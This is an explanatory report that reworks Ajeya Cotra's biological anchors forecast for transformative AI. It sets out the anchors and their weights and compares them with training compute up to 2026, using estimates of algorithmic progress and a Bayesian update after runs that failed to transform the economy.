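# Reweighting the biological anchors after training runs passed the compute of a human lifetime

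## The biological anchors and their original weights

Biological anchors are quantities from biology that forecasters use to estimate how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and forecasters can roughly estimate how much computation a brain does in a second, how much it does while a child grows up, and how much all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. Each of these estimates suggests a different amount of computation for training a machine.

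Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on this idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, defined below. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She released it as a draft in four parts, with a note that the conclusions were her own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarized the draft in 2022 and judged that it had probably influenced AI safety researchers in a major way, although few people had likely read all of its 200-odd pages.

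A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total computation of a training run, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. In the notation used for these totals, 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Cotra's anchors range from about 1e24 FLOP for one human lifetime to about 1e41 FLOP for evolution, a gap of seventeen orders of magnitude. She gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it is the right guide to the computation required.

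Those weights date from when the largest training runs used about 1e23 FLOP. By 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the raw figure for a human lifetime, and PaLM did not transform the economy. Whether the weights should change, and by how much, depends on what each anchor measures and the reasons for its original weight.

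### How much compute, and when

Cotra wanted to know when an AI developer might be able to obtain enough computation ("compute") to train a transformative model. Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast covers the narrower case of a single trained model that has this effect when its owners run many copies of it. In economic terms, she had in mind a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate, from about 3% a year to 30%. A model might do this by taking over a large share of existing jobs, or by speeding up research so much that some other powerful technology arrives within a couple of years.

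She estimated separately how much compute the training run would need and in what year somebody could pay for it. The compute estimate assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and gives researchers two to five years to work out the details. Fixing the methods at 2020 keeps the biology separate from the economics. The anchors give the compute required with 2020 methods, and later improvements in algorithms reduce it year by year.

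For the affordability half, Epoch AI lists three trends in the model:

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

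Before any of the limits apply, these rates together raise the training requirement a developer can meet by one order of magnitude roughly every two and a half years. If the true requirement is three orders of magnitude lower than an anchor suggests, a developer can meet it seven or eight years earlier.

The approach treats compute as the main obstacle. Epoch AI offers some support for this, noting that several methods that now dominate the field are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. It also reports that training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky points out that a training run also needs researchers, preliminary experiments and a way for the model to attempt the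 important task an enormous number of times. Such a way might be very hard to find, in which case a developer could afford the compute years before knowing how to use it.

### The brain's computing rate

Most of the anchors depend on one number, the computing rate of a human brain. Cotra used about 1e15 FLOP/s. As Karnofsky explains, she drew on a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

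The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s describes how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does, since a brain does not perform floating-point arithmetic. One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. A human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, which makes about 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second in total. A computer might need between one and a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, so the plausible range widens to about 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The midpoint of that range in orders of magnitude is 1e15.

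An uncertainty of two orders of magnitude in each direction affects the anchors differently. The lifetime anchor changes in direct proportion, so its raw total could be anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. The effect on the neural-network anchors is almost twice as many orders of magnitude, because a larger model also needs more training data. Cotra estimates that each order of magnitude in model size adds about two orders of magnitude to training compute.

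She also assumed that a transformative model would use about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time needed to process three or four words. Karnofsky explains the factor of ten as an allowance for the possibility that artificial networks are less efficient than brains.

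Existing models provide a rough check on this scale. By the same method, GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, comes out slightly smaller than a mouse brain, and most earlier models are closer to a honeybee's. If the scale is right, the models of 2020 should have been clearly less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. Cotra thought this did not obviously conflict with what she saw. The check is weak because there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a mouse.

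### The six anchors

**Lifetime.** Under this anchor, training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, when Cotra supposes a person reaches peak productivity. That is 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or 1e24 FLOP. She thought this figure too low for the methods of 2020 and adjusted it upward, to a median of about 1e28 FLOP.

**Evolution.** This anchor uses the total computation of every animal nervous system from the first neurons to modern humans, about 1e41 FLOP. It is the right guide if human engineers search for intelligent systems about as efficiently as natural selection did.

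Evolution selected among genomes, which hold about 7.5e8 bytes, rather than specifying each connection in the brain. The **genome anchor** therefore assumes a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and has as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the genome has bytes. The median is about 3e33 FLOP.

The three **neural network** anchors also start from the brain's computing rate, but they give the model about 3e14 parameters, as many as an ordinary network running at that rate would have had in 2020. Cotra extrapolated from existing models to estimate how much data a network that large would need. The three versions differ in effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to determine whether a change to the model helped.

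- With a short horizon, feedback arrives within 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes). Predicting the next word of a text is close to the lower end. The median is about 1e31 FLOP.
- With a medium horizon, it takes from 17 subjective minutes to 1.7 weeks, and the median is about 3e34 FLOP.
- With a long horizon, it takes from 1.7 weeks to 32 years. Cotra had in mind abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations, above all the ability to learn new skills quickly. The median is about 1e38 FLOP.

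The table puts the anchors in order of the compute they imply.

| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years (1e24 FLOP before adjustment) | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Computing rate of the brain | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Bytes in the human genome, with the computing rate of the brain | 3e33 | 10% |
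| Neural network, medium horizon | Computing rate of the brain | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Computing rate of the brain | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal nervous systems | 1e41 | 10% |
| All of these are too low | None | No estimate | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself. Epoch AI's summary instead gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and a median of 1e32, the long horizon 20% and 1e37, and the genome a median of 1e33. The three neural-network weights add up to 65% in both versions, so the weights differ only in whether five percentage points go to the short or the long horizon. The report also mistakenly gives 8.8 hours as the lower limit of the long horizon, which fits neither the median of one year nor the width of three orders of magnitude stated for that category. A limit of 1.7 weeks fits both, and Epoch AI gives the equivalent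 figure of 1e6 seconds.

### Where the weights came from

Cotra set the weights without measurements, starting with the case that required the most compute and working down. She described the split between the anchors as a matter of intuitive priors on which people may differ.

She first estimated a chance of about 90% that the compute of evolution, or less, would be enough. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce, such as recognizing objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Her example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. By her count, its entire training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history, and on that basis it should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every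 anchor is too low. She could see a case for raising that to 25%, but not to 50% or more.

She next put the chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough at about 80%. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default. It assumes a model ten times the size of the brain, data needs that grow as they do for existing networks, and no shortcut for skills that unfold over months. She could imagine someone putting the probability closer to a third, but not much lower.

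That left the cheaper anchors, each of which drops one of the cautious assumptions:

- The medium horizon got the largest weight, 30%. Cotra expected that human feedback, imitation of experts and the division of long tasks into short steps would reduce the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude from the default.
- The short horizon got 20%. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training, with longer skills following at little extra expense.
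- The genome got 10%. She doubted that anyone could soon design an architecture as compact as a genome, but thought its size might indicate how much a model has to learn over long horizons.
- The lifetime anchor got 5%. Models needed far more examples than people do to learn comparable skills, and if so little compute were enough, some wealthy company would probably have trained a transformative model already.

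These add up to 65%. The long horizon received the 15% needed to reach 80%, and evolution the 10% needed to reach 90%, so both weights are remainders. Anyone who raises the weight of a low-compute anchor and keeps the 80% and 90% totals must therefore lower the weight of the long horizon or of another anchor that requires less compute than the long horizon.

Each weight is the probability that an anchor describes the *smallest* amount of compute that would work. If 1e31 FLOP is enough, then 1e38 is also enough, but that does not increase the weight on the long-horizon anchor.

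The division between short, medium and long horizons matters most, because it covers 65% of the total weight and spans seven orders of magnitude. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found the treatment of task length more contentious than anything else in the analysis, and that some of them expected the important tasks, perhaps all of them, to fall at the end that requires the least compute. He agreed that the report leaned conservative on this point. Cotra named the effective horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty, and said that she had first leaned toward the long horizon before becoming unsure.

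### From six anchors to one distribution

Each anchor is a probability distribution over FLOP, and the table shows only the medians. Before combining the anchors, Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero, because AlphaStar had used about that much compute, at a cost of around $1 million, and was not transformative. She also reduced the probabilities between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with the reduction shrinking steadily as compute rises, arguing that companies would have paid for somewhat larger runs if they had expected a very large profit. She made no change above 1e27 FLOP.

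This cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors lost less than 5%. Cotra then rescaled each distribution to add up to one again, which moved the lifetime anchor's median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. She counted the lost probability against an anchor when she set its weight, so the lifetime anchor's 5% weight already includes a penalty for the absence of transformative AI in 2020.

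The combined distribution is a weighted sum. For any amount of compute *F*,

P(*F*) = 0.05 × lifetime(*F*) + 0.20 × short(*F*) + 0.10 × genome(*F*) + 0.30 × medium(*F*) + 0.15 × long(*F*) + 0.10 × evolution(*F*),

where each term is the probability that the anchor gives to *F*. The six weights add up to 0.90. The last 0.10 has no location on the scale, and in those cases Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

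The weights in the table imply a probability of at least 12.5% that the requirement is below 1e31 FLOP, from half of the short-horizon weight and at least half of the lifetime weight. Adding the weights in order of the anchors' medians gives running totals of 5%, 25%, 35% and 65%, so the overall median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, around 3e34 FLOP. This figure is approximate because the distributions are wide and overlap. With only 5% of the weight, the lifetime anchor had little influence on the original forecast, and removing it would barely have moved the median.

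For each later year, Cotra lowered the requirements to allow for better algorithms and calculated how much of the distribution the largest affordable training run could reach. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Epoch AI gives the model's probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. It adds that she expected the model to overstate the chance of early arrival, because of obstacles such as regulation, and to understate the chance in later decades, when researchers would probably have found approaches that do not rely on scaling up 2020 methods.

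## In what sense training runs have passed the lifetime anchor

Training runs have clearly passed the raw lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP. The adjusted anchor has a median of 1e28 FLOP, about twenty times the compute of the largest training run with a public estimate. But that median assumes 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms achieve more with each operation. A fairer comparison therefore uses 2020-equivalent FLOP, the compute a run would have needed to reach the same result with 2020 algorithms. On that measure, the largest known run could be anywhere from a seventh of the median to several hundred times the median, depending on how fast algorithms have improved.

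### The raw figure

The table lists some of the largest training runs since 2019.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | 1e23 | Not graded |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 1e23 | Not graded |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5e24 | Not graded |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8e25 | High precision |
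| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4e25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6e26 | High precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | 5e26 | Not graded |

The AlphaStar figure is Cotra's. The GPT-3 figure comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and is accurate only to the order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated the rest. It calculates compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data when the developer has published both. For GPT-4, it used the hardware and the length of the training run.

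When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of about five at the upper end of the 90% interval. Even a fivefold error would leave GPT-4 above 1e24 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 public models at 1e25 FLOP or more, at least ten times the raw lifetime figure.

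The brain's computing rate is much less certain than the compute of the runs. Carlsmith's range for that rate puts the raw lifetime figure anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, and the largest runs have now passed that whole range. AlphaStar had already passed the low end in 2019, and Grok 3, the first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, passed the high end in February 2025.

Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. At that rate, the lifetime total would be 1e30 FLOP, far above any known training run. He warns that his numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His estimates also concern how much computing power would be enough, which may be well above the minimum.

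No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known run in a summary that links to data from July 2026, and its *Data Insights* for September to mid-November 2026 include no training compute estimates for new models. The true record is probably higher than 5e26 FLOP. Extrapolating earlier trends, Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

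### Why Cotra moved the figure up

Cotra first multiplied the raw figure by about a thousand, which gave a median of 1e27 FLOP. She called the size of this shift somewhat arbitrary but had several reasons to expect more than one order of magnitude.

Cotra allowed a factor of ten for the size of a transformative model but a factor of a thousand for the lifetime total, partly because of work by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He had briefly compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts and found that the devices tended to consume 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in use and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought that the brain's computing rate was more like energy consumption, and that the computation of a lifetime was more like the cost of manufacture.

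The models of 2020 also learned from far more experience than a person has. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and Cotra saw no reason to expect data needs to fall much before transformative AI. A model larger than the brain would need even more data. Finally, infants may be born with expectations about faces, language and how objects behave. A developer would have to build these in by trial and error, or use extra training to teach them to the model.

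She gave the shift a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail toward higher compute, so the adjusted anchor is a loose prediction. It gives about even odds that the requirement is above 1e28 FLOP, and a run slightly larger than that would rule out only a little more than half of the distribution.

The last tenfold increase, from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, came when Cotra excluded the levels of compute that companies could already afford. Before that, the lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that a run smaller than AlphaStar's would have been enough to transform the world, and a large chance that a budget of $30 million to $1 billion, which several companies could have paid, would have been enough. It also implied that economic growth might have jumped tenfold without passing through intermediate rates. Cotra accepted that markets make mistakes, but she would have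 expected AI to be adding much more economic value already if such a cheap run could transform the world.

In 2020 this argument relied on companies having chosen not to spend sums within her range, but they have since done so. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used 310 GWh of electricity. That cost works out to about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, ten times what DeepMind got for the roughly $1 million it spent on AlphaStar.

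### The adjusted median in actual FLOP

No known run has come close to 1e28 FLOP; Grok 4 used a twentieth of that. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At a fivefold rate, the largest run would reach 1e28 FLOP in 2027, a little under two years after Grok 4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a slower rate of 3.6-fold a year, which is also based on Epoch AI data and accounts for spending, the price of compute and the length of training runs. At that rate, the largest run would reach 1e28 FLOP about six months later.

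Both dates assume steady growth, but recent growth has been uneven. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects growth to return to trend, though perhaps not for long, and mentions shortages of high-quality text and of environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Meanwhile, companies have kept building data centers, so they have more compute relative to the size of their training runs.

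It is also unclear what to count when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger. Including it could raise a small model's total by an order of magnitude or more, but the choice matters less for the largest training runs. If Grok 4 had learned from another model trained with as much compute, counting both would raise the total only to 1e27 FLOP, a tenth of the adjusted median.

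### The adjusted median in 2020-equivalent FLOP

Comparing 5e26 FLOP with 1e28 ignores five years of better algorithms. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a fixed result by *g* each year, a run that uses *F* FLOP in year *t* is worth

*F* × *g*^(*t* − 2020)

in 2020-equivalent FLOP. Everything then depends on *g*.

Cotra assumed a different rate for each anchor, and a limit on the total improvement to be had by 2100:

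| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Maximum total reduction | Median in 2020 | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 1e28 | 1e26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 1e31 | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3e33 | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3e34 | 3e31 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 1e38 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 1e41 | 1e36 |

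Her figure of 3e29 for the short horizon is slightly higher than a full hundredfold reduction would give. The anchors that require more compute also have more room for improvement. The lifetime anchor improves at the slowest rate and shares the lowest limit on improvement, so better algorithms could never bring its median below 1e26 FLOP.

With a halving every 3.5 years, five years of progress reduce the requirement by a factor of 2^(5/3.5), or about 2.7. A run of 5e26 FLOP in 2025 is then equivalent to about 1.3e27 FLOP in 2020, roughly a seventh of the adjusted median. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest known run has therefore not passed the adjusted lifetime anchor. Her model gives no single figure for this run, which would be equivalent to 2.8e27 FLOP under the rate she gave the medium horizon.

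She guessed her rates, starting from a measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They had retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Software for linear programming, a family of optimization problems, had improved even faster, with a halving every 13 months over 21 years.

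Cotra then slowed these rates, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Large groups of researchers could work directly on image classification because it had a clear benchmark, but no one could measure progress toward a transformative model that way. Such a model might also depend on progress in several areas at once, such as language, vision and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that some readers would want to speed the rates up instead.

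Later measurements on language models showed much faster algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its year of publication. They measured algorithmic progress as the effect of the year with size and data held constant. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the threefold rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI.

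*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures performance by benchmark results instead of error in predicting text. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and compares the compute that earlier and later models needed to reach the same point on it. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. This report uses a rate of sixfold a year to test what faster progress would imply.

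The next table applies these rates to a run of 5e26 FLOP in 2025.

| Assumed rate | Improvement over five years | 2020-equivalent FLOP | Multiple of the adjusted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3.5 years (Cotra, lifetime anchor) | 2.7 | 1.3e27 | 0.13 |
| Halving every 16 months (image classifiers) | 13 | 6.7e27 | 0.67 |
| Halving every 14 months (slow end for language models) | 20 | 1e28 | 1 |
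| Threefold a year | 243 | 1.2e29 | 12 |
| Sixfold a year | 7,776 | 4e30 | 390 |

The run passes the adjusted median if algorithms improved by more than about 1.8-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers falls just short. For language models, the slow end of the range almost exactly meets this rate, and the central estimates are well above it. If the language-model evidence is sound and carries over to transformative AI, the largest runs have passed the adjusted median in 2020-equivalent FLOP, probably by about an order of magnitude.

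That conclusion does not fit easily with Cotra's limit. By early 2024, algorithms improving at a threefold rate would have used up the hundredfold improvement she allowed the lifetime anchor. The limit may have been too low, or gains in predicting text may not bring equal gains toward a transformative model. Keeping the limit would reduce the value of the 2025 run from 1.2e29 to 5e28 FLOP, which is still five times the adjusted median.

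### Why there is no single conversion rate

The formula above treats algorithmic progress as a fixed discount on training runs of any size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the previous decade. Earlier work had estimated a total improvement of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The innovations tested accounted for less than tenfold, and the paper estimated from the literature that others contributed less than a further tenfold.

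They found that most of the missing improvement came from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. After allowing for this, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold at the scale of the largest runs. Small models had improved much more slowly than the usual figures suggest.

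Suppose, for example, that an old and a new method perform equally well at 1e18 FLOP, and that above this point every order of magnitude of compute with the new method is worth 1.2 orders with the old one. The new method then saves a factor of 2.5 in compute at 1e20 FLOP and a factor of 40 at 1e26 FLOP, with no further change to the algorithm. A researcher who measured the saving on small models would badly underestimate the saving on large ones.

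The largest runs of 2025 used thousands of times more compute than those of 2020, so any innovation since 2020 whose benefit grows with scale would help them more than tests on small models indicate. But the largest scale-dependent gain came from the transformer, which dates from 2017 and which GPT-3 already used. Cotra's 2020 baseline therefore includes that gain, and a yearly rate of progress averaged over 2012 to 2023 may be too high for the years after 2020. This is a reasonable starting point for defending her view that the adjusted lifetime anchor remains out of reach.

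The measured rate of progress also depends on the task. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that it can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already found most of the improvements available on the easy ones, and that a rate taken from AlexNet was therefore too low for frontier AI. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. That price is separate from the cost of training, but forecasters face the same difficulty in picking a level to hold fixed.

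Some apparent algorithmic progress also comes from compute that the usual totals leave out. A small model that learns from the output of a large one may match last year's best system with very little training compute of its own, and anyone who compares only those two training runs will credit the whole saving to better algorithms. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are hard to compare for a similar reason, since they use extra compute each time someone runs them. Epoch AI therefore does not estimate their training compute from benchmark scores.

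For the capabilities that matter most, a 2020-equivalent may not exist. No one has trained a model with 2020 methods on 1e28 FLOP, and no one knows whether such a model would match the best models of 2025 or whether 2020 methods would level off below them at any amount of compute. A range of 1e28 to 4e30 FLOP for the 2025 run is a fair reading of the measurements on language models. But the range is more a collection of answers to slightly different questions than a single measurement, and its lower end deserves more attention than it would if the only uncertainty were statistical.

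### Whether transformative AI has arrived

These runs count as evidence about the lifetime anchor only if none of them produced transformative AI. Besides the tenfold rise in economic growth, Cotra described transformative AI as raising the value that AI adds each year from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026.

AI seems to be becoming much more useful in research, one of the routes to transformation that Cotra had in mind. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. These figures measure how much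 researchers use AI, not how much faster their research is going, and they may partly reflect a greater willingness to admit using it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged in 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects.

The harder problem is that if a model transforms the world by speeding up research, the effects may not appear until a couple of years after it is trained. A developer could therefore already have trained such a model without any trace of it in the growth statistics. The effect also depends on how many copies the owner can run, and that number is rising quickly. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

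We can therefore say "not yet" more firmly about older models. People have used GPT-4 for more than three years, so we can safely say that a run of 2e25 FLOP with the methods of 2023 did not transform the economy. The case is nearly as strong for the 2025 runs of around 5e26 FLOP, though developers have had less time to find out what those models can do. It is much weaker for the models of autumn 2026, whose training compute is not public and whose effects on research have only begun to appear. If one of them later proves to have been transformative, the requirement may lie close to the adjusted lifetime anchor.

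## How evidence should change the weights

A training run that fails to produce transformative AI is evidence about the anchors, and so are the abilities of the resulting model. The failure is easier to account for, because each anchor is a probability distribution over the compute required and so implies a chance of failure for a run of any size. The new weights can be calculated from those chances, and only the lifetime anchor's weight changes much. The abilities of models could change the weights much more, but there is no formula for what a model trained with less than the required compute should be able to do.

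### A failed run

Suppose a developer trains a model with *C* FLOP, counted in 2020-equivalent terms, and the model does not transform the economy. Under any given anchor, the chance of this is the probability that the requirement exceeds *C*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each weight by that chance and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one again:

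new weight = *w* × *S*(*C*) / (sum of *w* × *S*(*C*) over all anchors)

Here *w* is an anchor's old weight and *S*(*C*) is the probability, under that anchor, that the requirement exceeds *C*. The same calculation applies to the 10% that Cotra reserved for the case where every anchor is too low, with *S*(*C*) = 1.

The illustrative table below uses Cotra's weights and medians but simplifies her distributions. Each anchor becomes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The failed run is 1.2e29 FLOP, the value of the largest known run of 2025 if algorithms improve threefold a year. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude, or 0.54 standard deviations, above the lifetime anchor's median, so under that anchor there is a 29% chance that the requirement is higher than the failed run.

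| Anchor | Weight before | Chance that the requirement exceeds 1.2e29 | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 29.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 83.2% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Genome | 10% | 98.6% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 99.7% | 29.9% | 32.2% |
| Long horizon | 15% | Almost 100% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Evolution | 10% | Almost 100% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| All of these are too low | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

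The lifetime anchor loses about two-thirds of its weight, and the other weights change little. The products add up to 92.9%, the chance of failure that these weights implied before the run. Because failure was already so likely, it can raise no weight by more than about 8% of its old value.

Success would have been far more informative. It would have raised the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to 49% and the short horizon's from 20% to 47%, and reduced evolution's to almost zero. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the updated weights, weighted by the probability of each outcome, always equals the original weight. For the lifetime anchor, 0.929 × 1.6% plus 0.071 × 49% is 5%.

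The result for the lifetime anchor depends on the assumptions:

- At Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, the run is worth only 1.3e27 FLOP and the anchor keeps 3.4%. At sixfold a year, the run is worth 4e30 FLOP, the anchor falls to 0.6%, and the short horizon falls to 13.5%.
- If the lifetime anchor alone has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, closer to what Cotra gave it, it keeps 2.2%.
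- With the slightly different weights and medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, it again ends at 1.6%.

The starting weights matter at least as much. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that she had first tried weighting all the anchors equally, which gave a median date close to her final one but quite different chances of arrival within five or ten years. With 15% on each anchor and 10% on none of them, the same failed run reduces the lifetime anchor's weight to 5.1%, almost exactly the starting weight Cotra settled on.

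Failure also changes the distribution within each anchor, because it removes all probability below *C*. In the illustration, the lifetime anchor's median rises from 1e28 to about 1.2e30 FLOP, more than a million times the raw lifetime figure. After enough failures, the anchor has little connection to the computation of a human lifetime.

The rule assumes that a run with enough compute succeeds. Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to work out the details, while a commercial run is a single attempt with the data and methods a company has at the time. If a run with enough compute still has a 50% chance of failing, the lifetime anchor's multiplier rises from 0.29 to 0.65, and the anchor's weight falls only to 3.4%. The same correction can account for the chance that a recent model is transformative but its effects have not appeared yet.

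Even with these adjustments, each failed run slightly raises the weight of the evolution anchor, however capable the model was. An anchor loses weight only if it made failure less likely than the anchors did on average, and under the evolution anchor failure is practically certain at any compute a developer can reach soon. A forecaster who looked only at failures would therefore drift toward the highest anchors even as models improved, and only evidence about what the models can do could reverse that drift.

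### Why the weights form an average

The rule treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, one of which is right. The economist David Roodman questioned this in an April 2020 review, reproduced in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. He argued that all the anchors are meant to estimate the same quantity, so in principle Cotra should multiply their distributions together instead of averaging them. Averaging discards the information that they ought to agree.

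Multiplying the distributions gives strange results when they are far apart. Suppose the lifetime anchor has a median of 1e28 FLOP and the evolution anchor 1e41, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Their product is a narrower bell curve centered on about 3e34 FLOP, more than three standard deviations from either median. Roodman acknowledged this and explained that the combined curve peaks at the least unlikely value given both estimates.

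He was less interested in the mechanical calculation than in finding one framework that reconciles the anchors, and he came to favor one with two levels of training. At the inner level, a single network learns, as an animal does while it matures. At the outer level, researchers search through possible designs, as evolution did, and each complete training run is one step in that search.

In the replies, one commenter objects that multiplying is right for separate measurements of one thing, but the anchors are competing hypotheses. The first transformative model cannot need both a short and a long horizon, so there is no reason to require those two anchors to agree. Another commenter points out that the evolution anchor was never Cotra's best estimate. She did not adjust it for engineers searching more efficiently than natural selection, and she treated the total as a soft upper bound.

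The objection to multiplying is sound, because Cotra's weights concern the smallest sufficient amount of compute, and only one anchor can give that. But Roodman's two levels show a limit of the update rule. The anchors share inputs, above all the brain's computing rate, so a better estimate of that rate would move several medians at once. Changing the weights cannot represent this, and a forecaster would have to recalculate the distributions before reweighting.

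### The preemptive update

When Cotra cut the probability of requirements below 1e27 FLOP, she was already applying a version of the failure rule to training runs that nobody had done. Readers of her report call this the preemptive update.

In the Filan interview she explained it in dollars. If a transformative model cost $1 million, it would almost certainly exist already. At $30 billion, she saw no reason to expect that somebody would have built one. Between those points, the reduction shrinks in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In terms of compute, the share of probability removed at *F* FLOP is roughly

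(27 − log₁₀ *F*) / 4

for *F* between 1e23 and 1e27, so she removed about half of the probability at 1e25 FLOP. People who expected transformative AI within about five years told her that she gave markets too much credit and was ruling out their view in advance. She agreed that she was, though not absolutely.

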